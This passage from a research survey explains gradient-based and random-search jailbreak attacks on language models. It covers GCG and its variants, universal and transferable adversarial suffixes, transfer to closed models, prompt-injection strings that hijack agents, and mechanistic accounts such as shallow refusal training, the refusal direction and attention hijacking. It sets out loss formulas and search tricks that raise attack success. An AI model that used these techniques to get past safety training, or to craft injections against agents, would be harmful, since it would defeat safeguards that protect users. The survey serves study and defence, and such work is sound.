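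GBDA and PEZ did very badly, even though Zou and colleagues ran 16 searches at once for each target and kept the best result. Jia and colleagues also report that in a 2023 attack competition, the organizers' versions of GBDA and PEZ succeeded only 0.1% and 0.2% of the time. Since then, most researchers working on token-level jailbreaks have built on coordinate search.

### Later coordinate searches

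Later methods keep the basic GCG step but change parts of it, and some try to improve the shortlist. Faster-GCG penalizes tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, because the estimate is least reliable for them. In the pancake example, a large enough penalty would have moved "seven" down the list. Li and colleagues found that the penalty raised the agreement between estimated and actual rankings from 0.044 to 0.285, which is still poor.

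TAO-Attack addresses the same flaw differently. A real embedding has thousands of dimensions, and a token can get a good estimate because it lies in the right direction or merely because it is far away. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens whose direction best matches the direction in which the loss falls fastest, then takes into account how far each would move the embedding.

GCG treats all token positions alike, but Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, noticed that the best swaps usually replaced a token whose own gradient was positive, meaning that having less of that token should lower the loss. Their method, MAGIC, changes only tokens with positive gradients, several at a time. On Llama-2 it succeeded on 74% of requests, compared with 54% for GCG, and ran up to 1.5 times as fast.

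Most of the 20 tokens seem to contribute to the attack. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested this by learning a weight for each position during the search and deleting the tokens at positions with low weights. It could remove only 4.1% of a 20-token suffix on average, and 7.5% of a 30-token one, with little change in the success rate.

A search can also make more use of what it has already computed. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, borrowed a standard trick from the training of neural networks and replaced the current gradient with a running average:

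average ← μ × average + (1 − μ) × current gradient

When μ is 0, this is ordinary GCG. In a short search of 20 steps on Vicuna, the average raised the success rate on single requests from 75.0% to at most 76.6%, which is within the variation between runs. The average helped more when one suffix had to work for many requests, where the gradient changes abruptly as the search moves from one request to the next.

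Jia and colleagues combined three changes in a method they call I-GCG. The first is to merge swaps. After testing the single swaps as usual, the program takes the seven best, applies them cumulatively, and tests the suffixes with one change, two changes and so on. The second is to start from a suffix that already worked on an easier request instead of a row of exclamation marks. The third leaves the search alone and lengthens the target opening, so that the model also describes its own output as harmful. They tested each change separately on Llama-2, with 50 requests:

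| Method | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 |
| Longer target opening | 82% | 955 |
| Merged swaps | 72% | 418 |
| Borrowed starting suffix | 68% | 64 |
| All three changes | 100% | 55 |

The new target increases success the most, but it makes the search slower. The borrowed suffix speeds up the search the most, although the step counts leave out the work of finding that suffix.

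TAO-Attack's results also suggest that the target matters more than the search. Its loss rewards the target opening as usual but subtracts credit if a refusal is likely to follow it:

L = −log p(t | q, s) + α × log p(refusal | q, s, t)

where α sets the weight of the second term. Once the model produces the opening, a second version of the loss penalizes whatever harmless continuation came after it. In Xu and colleagues' breakdown, GCG with the I-GCG target succeeded on 55% of requests. Their new rule for choosing tokens raised this to 65%. Replacing the I-GCG target with the refusal penalty took it to 100%, and cut the average number of steps from 620 to 261.

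These gains may not carry over to other models. Most of the comparisons rely on Llama-2 because GCG does poorly enough on it to leave room for improvement. For the Faster-GCG paper, Li and colleagues ran several methods on five open-weight models released between July 2023 and February 2026. Each got 500 steps of 64 evaluations, an eighth of the original GCG budget. Their success rate is an average harmfulness score from two judge models, using the best of ten suffixes per request:

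| Model | GCG | I-GCG | TAO-Attack | Faster-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.2% | 89.6% | 68.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7% | 43.1% | 50.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80.6% | 77.1% | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.9% | 58.2% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Average | 65.8% | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.5% |

I-GCG is far ahead on Llama-2 but behind plain GCG on the other four models. TAO-Attack's advantage nearly disappears on average. The comparison somewhat favours Faster-GCG, since its developers ran the tests and chose the small budget it was designed for. Even so, the I-GCG results strongly suggest that researchers had partly been learning how to attack Llama-2 in particular. GCG, a method from 2023, did better on Qwen3.5-4B, from February 2026, than on Llama-2.

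Faster-GCG clearly needs less computation than GCG. On Llama-2, it reached a success rate of 66.0% with 64 evaluations per step, while GCG reached 65.5% with 512. Each attack took 7 minutes instead of 49. GCG wastes about 6% of its evaluations on suffixes it has already tested. Faster-GCG would repeat itself far more because it concentrates on the top of the shortlist, so it keeps a record of tested suffixes. Without the record, its success rate fell to 42.2%, well below that of GCG.

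Li and colleagues got a bigger improvement by lengthening the string from 20 tokens to 40 and putting it before the request instead of after it, which raised the average over the five models from 69.5% to 78.1%.

### Search without gradients

Since the gradient ranks tokens so poorly, a search might work without it. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard tried this with RAILS, a method they describe in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026). At each step, RAILS makes a large batch of random single-token swaps, computes the loss for each, and keeps the best. It uses neither a gradient to narrow down the tokens nor a hand-written template like the one Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) gave their random search.

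In its plainest form, RAILS did about as well as GCG. Nurlanov and colleagues gave both methods 20 tokens and 250,000 evaluations on Llama-2, and RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points), compared with 45% (±5 points) for GCG. The usual explanation for GCG's success is that the gradient steers the search towards good tokens. This result casts some doubt on that explanation, though only for one model, because RAILS chose its tokens at random.

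The full version of RAILS, which adds a stricter loss among other changes, reached a success rate of 80%. The ordinary loss can fall because "here is" has become more likely after "Sure", even though the model would never begin with "Sure". RAILS adds a fixed penalty for every target token that comes after the first mismatch between the target and the model's most likely answer. This favors matching the first token before the second. The penalty made little difference, as the success rate was still 77% without it.

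Nearly all the gain comes from how RAILS chooses among its strings. It keeps a history of every string it tests and picks 100 at the end. Half are the strings with the lowest loss. Because these tend to be near copies of one another, the other half are the best strings from randomly chosen steps. The model then generates an answer for each of the 100 strings, and a classifier checks which answers are harmful. Even when only one string went forward to the final test, the success rate was 78%.

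This makes the 80% a poor comparison with GCG's 45%, because GCG had to submit a single string chosen by its loss. The selection can also be used with gradient-based searches, and GCG would probably benefit from it. The result fits with those of I-GCG and TAO-Attack. By the end of a search, there are often strings that work, but the probability of the target opening doesn't reliably identify them.

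RAILS needs less access than GCG, but it still requires the probabilities of the output tokens. If a service returns only text, the attacker has to run the search on another model and hope that the string also works on the target.

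## Suffixes that work on many requests and many models

A suffix that GCG finds for one request on one model may also work for other requests or on other models. It is universal if it works for many requests on the same model, and it transfers if it works on a model other than the one the attacker searched on. A suffix can have either property without the other. For example, one suffix might work for many requests on a single model but fail on all others, while another might work on five models but only for one request.

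If a suffix works on many requests, the attacker doesn't have to run a new search for each one. Transfer from one model to another matters more for security, because it can expose closed models to attack even though their parameters are secret.

### Adding up the losses

To look for a suffix with both properties, Zou and colleagues add up the loss over several requests and several models:

L(s) = Σ_m Σ_j −log p_m(t_j | q_j, s)

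Here q_j is one of the requests, t_j is its target opening, and p_m is the probability that model m gives to that opening. Each request has its own opening, such as "Sure, here is a waffle recipe", but the suffix s is the same throughout. The GCG step is almost the same, except that the program adds up the gradients to make its shortlist and adds up the losses to choose the best swap. It limits the length of each gradient before adding them so that one request with a steep gradient doesn't dominate the shortlist.

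The search begins with one request, adds a second when the suffix works on the first, adds a third when it works on both, and so on. Zou and colleagues report that this gives better results than using all the requests from the start, but they don't explain why. A likely reason is that a suffix that already works on some requests is a much better starting point than a row of exclamation marks. Adding requests gradually also saves computation, because testing 512 candidate suffixes on 25 requests and two models takes 25,600 model runs per step.

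### One suffix, many requests

Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it worked for 88% of the original requests and 84% of the unseen ones. On Vicuna-7B, the figures were 100% and 98%. A suffix found with AutoPrompt also worked for 98% of the unseen requests on Vicuna, but for only 35% of them on Llama-2.

Oddly, 84% is well above the 56% that GCG achieved on Llama-2 with a separate search for each request. The universal search used more computation per suffix, which may explain the difference. If so, many of the individual searches probably failed even though a working suffix existed.

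There are two reasons to be careful with the 84%. First, the requests resemble one another. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) point out in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* that 25 requests in the original set contain the word "bomb", so an unseen request may be close to one used in the search. Second, the figure comes from one suffix, and results vary a lot between searches. When Meade and colleagues optimized three suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 together, two of the suffixes drew no harmful answers from either model.

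They also provide better evidence that universal suffixes exist. They optimized suffixes on 25 requests and tested them on four other collections of requests, which included hate speech and controversial topics. On models whose only training to refuse was imitating example answers, suffixes that worked on the original requests usually worked on the new ones too, though noticeably less well on one collection. The new requests were still short and similar in style.

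A suffix optimized for one request is usually much less general. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests on four open-weight models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. In a smaller test, they optimized 100 suffixes for each of 20 requests that Llama-3.2-1B refused. On average, a suffix worked on only 1.4% of the 20 requests.

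### The 2023 transfer results

For their transfer test, Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, starting from different random seeds. They optimized a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests and five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
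|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the figures in the last row, although the paper's text also gives 53.6% for GPT-4 without explaining the difference. An ensemble counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes works, or if the string that joins them does. The count for PaLM-2 is even looser, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers per string and needed only one to be harmful. The ensemble figures are a reasonable estimate of what an attacker can achieve by trying again after a refusal, but they overstate how reliable any single string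 is, especially on GPT-4, where no string worked more than 34.5% of the time.

Joining the suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4, which more often responded with requests for clarification. On Claude 2, even the ensemble succeeded on only about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues noticed what looked like a separate content filter in Claude's chat interface and suggest that it may have blocked some attempts.

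In the search on four models, transfer improved during the first half of the 500 steps and then got worse, while the loss on the source models levelled off. Zou and colleagues see the decline as a sign of overfitting, with the later swaps exploiting quirks of the source models that other models don't share. Nurlanov and colleagues found something similar when they varied the suffix length in RAILS, their gradient-free search. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama-2 itself, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

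### Attempts to reproduce the results

When Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG, they also tried the GCG strings that had worked on Vicuna-13B on other models. The strings succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, and never on Llama-2 or either Claude model. PAIR's readable prompts from Vicuna succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 27% on GPT-4.

The 4% for GPT-4 is consistent with the 46.9%, because the two tests differed in several ways. Chao and colleagues used strings optimized for single requests on a single model, and tried each string once. They also tested a later version of GPT-4, from January 2024 instead of March 2023. Zou and colleagues had told the companies about the attack before publishing it, and expected their published examples to stop working. Still, the contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Chao and colleagues' test suggests that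 one model's vulnerability is a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same company.

Meade and colleagues studied open-weight models instead, because a company can change a closed model or add filters without telling anyone. They optimized three suffixes on each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used, and tried them on 13 models. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers, which is stricter than the raw success rate because some models comply with harmful requests even without a suffix.

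Some suffixes transferred to models such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase was close to zero on the six models whose safety training included preference optimization (versions of Llama-2, Gemma and Starling). Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B didn't transfer between the two in either direction. Two other automated attacks, including AutoDAN, also transferred poorly to the six models.

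Meade and colleagues let their searches run for up to 24 hours, or about 1,730 steps on average, which could have reduced transfer if long searches overfit. They also repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original 500 steps, success measure and 388 test requests. They got similar results for Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT, and still found no transfer to Llama-2-7B. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They conclude that the original results were sound but came from a narrow choice of models.

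It is less clear whether preference optimization protects the six models. Meade and colleagues used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was about as easy to attack as a version trained by imitation. They suggest the amount of data or the model's size may also matter. Human attackers had also tested several of the six models extensively.

### Searching across tokenizers

GCG can add up gradients from several models only if they share a tokenizer, because each entry in the gradient refers to a particular token in the vocabulary. This is why Zou and colleagues combined closely related models such as Vicuna and Guanaco. RAILS uses no gradients, so it can combine models with different tokenizers. It computes the loss for each source model using that model's own tokenizer, then adds up the losses, giving more weight to models that the suffix doesn't yet work on.

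Nurlanov and colleagues report transfer rates of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tried up to 20 suffixes per request. Their detailed results show that no single combination of source models produced all three figures:

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
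| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna + Qwen | 78.0% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Using more source models clearly helped on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The evidence for mixing tokenizers is weaker. Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer, while Vicuna and Qwen don't, yet suffixes from the two pairs did equally well on GPT-4 and Gemini. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 in the set of three raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%, but it changed the model as well as the tokenizer. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 requests, so the increase would be four requests.

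### Why transfer is uneven

Zou and colleagues suggest that their attack worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. This makes Vicuna roughly a distilled copy of ChatGPT, or a model trained to imitate it, and attacks on image classifiers are known to transfer well from such copies to the original. They propose testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4.

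Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of this test on open-weight models. They trained a student model to imitate a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in some of the student's own refusals so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse. Jailbreaks then transferred better from the student to the target, including white-box attacks optimized on the student. The training data contained none of the target's answers to harmful requests, so the student must have picked up something more general than the target's safety training.

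The results for RAILS fit this explanation less well. Vicuna was a worse single source for attacks on GPT-3.5 than Qwen or Llama 2, but it should have been the best if imitating ChatGPT were the main cause. Qwen's developers may also have used text from ChatGPT, so this doesn't rule out the explanation, but it suggests that imitation is only part of the cause.

Angell and colleagues propose a broader explanation, that transfer depends on how similar the models are and how strongly the jailbreak works on the source model. They compared 20 open-weight models using 10,329 prompts built from 33 jailbreak strategies. They called two models similar if the models' internal activations grouped the same harmless prompts together. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other when the models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

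The second factor may explain why suffixes didn't transfer between the two sizes of Llama-2, even though the two models are presumably very similar. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, so there was little success to transfer.

Similarity between two models can't fully explain transfer, because suffixes can transfer much better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked fairly often on Qwen-2.5-3B, while suffixes from Qwen rarely worked on Llama. Qwen was also much easier than Llama to attack with suffixes found on the model itself. A suffix strong enough to work on a well-defended model may be more than strong enough for a weaker one.

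Ball and colleagues also looked for properties that predict whether a suffix will work on a new request. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. They could predict success much better from how far the suffix moved the model's activations away from the "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. This held within all four models and for transfer from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to tell.

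### Newer closed models

Several papers from 2026 still report high transfer rates, but mostly on old models. Xu and colleagues used TAO-Attack to optimize a suffix on Vicuna-7B, and it succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their test set included the 25 requests they had used in the search. The suffix had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash.

*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, so that it would produce more like them. The generator isn't given the request, so any success depends on the suffixes being fairly universal. Its success rate was 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These figures count a request as a success if any of the sampled suffixes works, so they are a poor measure of how well individual suffixes work. With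 100 independent suffixes, for example, each would need to work only 0.6% of the time for the total to reach 45%.

The most direct test on more recent models comes from Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used GCG on Qwen3-4B to find strings that would make an AI agent follow instructions hidden in an email or document. They kept only tasks where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once, then tried the same strings on other models:

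| Target | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attack transferred to a Qwen model almost 60 times larger, but hardly at all to models from other companies. This fits the idea that similar models share weaknesses, but the closed models may also just be harder to attack. Even when Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, a successor to PAIR that writes readable prompts, they succeeded at most 4.7% of the time. Their test involved prompt injection, where the attacker's instruction is often harmless in itself, such as sending an email, so a string that fails to hijack an agent might still make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

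*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that every earlier attack in its comparison scored 0% at getting past GPT-5's refusals. The comparison left out attacks that need white-box access to the target, so its results don't show how well GCG strings transfer. The paper's own method, which aims for a harmful meaning instead of a fixed opening, reached 18.67% on GPT-5 and 46.67% on the older GPT-4.1.

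## Why the suffixes work

A GCG suffix means nothing to a reader, yet adding it to an otherwise unchanged request can make a model answer in full instead of refusing. Researchers have looked for the cause in the opening words of the answer, the model's internal activations, and attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Their experiments on suffixes mostly used open-weight models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

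### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a 7B Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They then gave the same requests to the base models, which haven't been trained to refuse, and supplied the first words of the answer. Base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests with no opening supplied, 16.4% after "I cannot", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, people who say they can't do something don't usually go on to do it, and the base model has learned that pattern. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making a refusal phrase more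 likely.

To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and fed them to a chat model and its base model one token at a time. At each position they measured how far the two models disagreed about the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ_v p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the chat model assigns to token v, and q(v) is the base model's probability. D is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

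Suppose a base model asked for a pancake recipe opens with "Sure" half the time, and gives the recipe in 80% of those cases. Shallow training against pancake recipes might cut the probability of "Sure" to 0.001 but leave the probability of a recipe after "Sure" at 0.8. The chance of getting a recipe this way falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But a suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5 also restores the 0.4 chance of a recipe. This is why GCG can succeed by optimizing only the target opening.

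Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow because its data leaves out answers that start harmfully and then break off to refuse. People who write example answers don't write them this way. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it produced itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for continuing one.

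They tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases, the model learned to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. In the other half, it learned to refuse immediately. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's other abilities, and those abilities changed little. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on its original test set, and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the set of 330 requests.

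The same training cut the success rate of prefilled harmful openings to below 5%. If suffixes worked only by producing a compliant opening, the model should have resisted almost all of them too. GCG still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time, so suffixes probably do something more. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from depth, since half of the new examples were ordinary refusals.

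Another experiment supports the idea that the opening matters. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that mainly discouraged changes to the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. They don't present either method as a complete defence. Co-author Prateek Mittal says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper training is necessary but not sufficient.

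### The refusal direction

Inside a model, each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the model updates layer by layer. Researchers can treat these numbers as coordinates and test whether moving the activations in a particular direction changes what the model does. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

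They computed the difference r between each model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer, for each of the template tokens that follow the user's message, and kept the one direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. To remove it from an activation x, they computed

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. With two numbers instead of thousands, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4): the part along r̂ disappears and the rest stays.

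When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from models' activations at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga might be dangerous.

They then tested one suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, running 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random strings of the same length. For the plain requests, the activation at the last input token pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the optimized suffix, it looked much like the activation for a harmless request. With the random strings, it still pointed strongly along the refusal direction, so adding just any text doesn't have the same effect. But this was one suffix on one model,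 and the comparison doesn't establish that the weaker refusal signal caused the model to comply.

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transfer better when they move activations away from the refusal direction. They then added a term to GCG's loss that rewards this movement, and the best weight for the term was above zero. They also reworded requests to bring them closer to the refusal direction or further from it. Requests closer to it were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.18 on Llama 3.2 and −0.08 on Qwen, which leaves most of the variation between requests unexplained.

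In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested what causes jailbreaks to succeed by changing the model's activations to undo them. Their method, LOCA, starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak that gets the model to answer it. LOCA copies small pieces of the refused request's activations into the jailbreak's run, one at a time, until the model's first word is a refusal again. Each piece is the strength of one "concept" at one token. A concept is a direction in the activations that a separate network has learned to identify and that people can often interpret.

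Kumar and Ahuja drew on 10,800 attacks from 35 jailbreak methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed an average of about six internal changes to restore the refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. This is good evidence that a few internal differences are enough to decide whether the model complies or refuses, but it doesn't show that the differences are always the same. In one AutoDAN attack, which told the model to act in a "Developer Mode", two changes were enough to restore the refusal. One strengthened a concept linked to harmful requests, and the other weakened a concept linked to harmless questions about code. The jailbreak had apparently made the request look less dangerous and more like programming.

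LOCA counts a refusal as restored if the first token matches, which is only a rough guide to the whole answer. Its explanations can also be hard to believe. For the same AutoDAN attack, at an earlier layer of the model, the last change needed to bring back the refusal strengthened a concept linked to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that concept.

Other work also casts doubt on a single direction as the full explanation. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites later studies that found several independent refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and finds that jailbreaks vary in how they affect the two. DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, weakens the refusal signal while the model reads the request but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR's prompts do roughly the reverse, and an attack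 that disguises the request as code weakens both.

Arditi and colleagues' own results support this. After they removed the refusal direction from Llama-2-7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its standard safety instructions and 22.6% with them. GCG, which searched for a new suffix for each request, reached 34.5% with the instructions. So on this model, with the instructions in place, suffixes worked better than removing the direction. Either the suffixes also change something else, or the extracted direction was imperfect, which Arditi and colleagues acknowledge is likely.

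### Attention drawn away from the request

Attention is the only part of these models that moves information from one token to another. At each layer, it adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens to each token's activation. Many units, called heads, do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The last tokens before the answer belong to the chat template, so whatever the model has computed about the request must reach those tokens to affect the first word of the answer.

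In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. When the suffix was added, they attended mainly to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this on a larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention along one route at a time. Almost every attack failed when the template tokens could no longer attend to the suffix. Blocking other routes out of the suffix, such as the one to the opening words of the answer, only occasionally mattered.

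They also ran the test in reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from each successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then worked. Together, the two tests show that the route from the suffix to the template tokens is necessary for nearly all of these attacks and sufficient for most of them.

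The route seems to do more than produce the compliant opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that opening for the model and blocked the route again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. This fits with GCG's remaining success against Qi and colleagues' more deeply trained model, where the suffix also seems to contribute something besides the first few words of the response.

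To measure how much a suffix dominates, they used the fact that the attention output at a token is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. If a is the total at the last template token and a_s is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

(a_s · a) / (a · a)

and the shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including random words, formatting instructions and hand-written demands for compliance. In some layers, almost the whole output came from the suffix.

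This also helps explain why some suffixes are more universal than others. Although Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized each suffix for a single request, the best ones worked on 20–60% of the requests they tested. Across 350 suffixes, a suffix's share at layer 20 had a moderate rank correlation (0.55) with its universality. The pattern held even when they measured the share only in failed attacks, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

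Interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's loss to reward attention to the suffix, average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B was smaller, from 35.1% to 38.6%. They also scaled down the strongest 1% of connections from the user's message to the template tokens. This cut the success rate on a set of GCG prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and lowered scores on general tests by at most 2.2 percentage points.

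Almost all of this work put the searched-for tokens after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG with the tokens before the request instead. On Llama-2-7B, these prefixes succeeded on 35% of requests, compared with 40% for suffixes. On Qwen2.5-7B, prefixes succeeded on 60% and suffixes on 45%. In successful suffix attacks on Llama-2, the later layers attended more to the added tokens, as the attention explanation predicts. In successful prefix attacks, only the early layers attended more to the added tokens, and most layers attended mainly to the request. Eddoubi and colleagues report the same trend in the other models they tested.

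An attack can therefore succeed without drawing most of the attention away from the request. But the two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to the template tokens, while Eddoubi and colleagues measured how much the first words of the answer attended to the prefix and the request.

Position also affects what the added tokens can do. In these models, a token takes in information only from tokens before it. A suffix therefore can't alter the activations at the request's tokens, so it has to interfere with what later tokens take in from them. A prefix can alter those activations directly. The model might then attend to the request as usual but get a distorted version of it. This would explain why the early layers attend to the prefix, although attention scores alone can't confirm it.

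The nonsense strings that Rando and Vaiter found are harder to explain by attention, because they contain no request to draw attention away from.

### How the explanations fit together

For an ordinary suffix, the three explanations mostly describe one process at different levels. The suffix dominates the information that reaches the template tokens, so the attention heads that would normally produce a refusal signal pick up less of the request. The signal is then weak when the model chooses its first word, and the answer opens with compliance. Safety training did little to change what the model writes after such an opening, so the model keeps complying.

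The evidence for the links between these steps comes from different models and attacks. Arditi and colleagues connected attention to the refusal direction, but only for one suffix on one small model. *HARC* connects the internal signals to shallow training. With DAN and PAIR, the signals for harmfulness and refusal return strongly during the answer, but too late to change its course. *JailbreakScope*, which covers five models and seven kinds of jailbreak, reports a similar overall pattern, in which jailbreaks strengthen the components that favour compliance and weaken those that produce refusals.

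The explanations compete if each is meant to be the whole cause. The opening is not all that matters, because blocking the suffix's influence after a compliant opening usually stopped the attack. Drawing attention away is not necessary either, because prefixes worked without it. A weakened refusal signal is the best candidate for a step that all these attacks share, because it could be produced in more than one way. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend studying refusal directions alongside attention for this reason, but they measured only attention.

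### What the attacks imply about how refusal is learned

The claim that safety training teaches a model to react to familiar phrasings is separate from the claim that it doesn't teach the model to make a lasting judgment about the request, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

The claim about familiar phrasings has some support, but suffixes are an awkward way to test it because they change the context of a request and leave its wording the same. Rando and Vaiter found that models assign extremely low probability to the nonsense strings in their study, so safety training is unlikely to have included anything similar.

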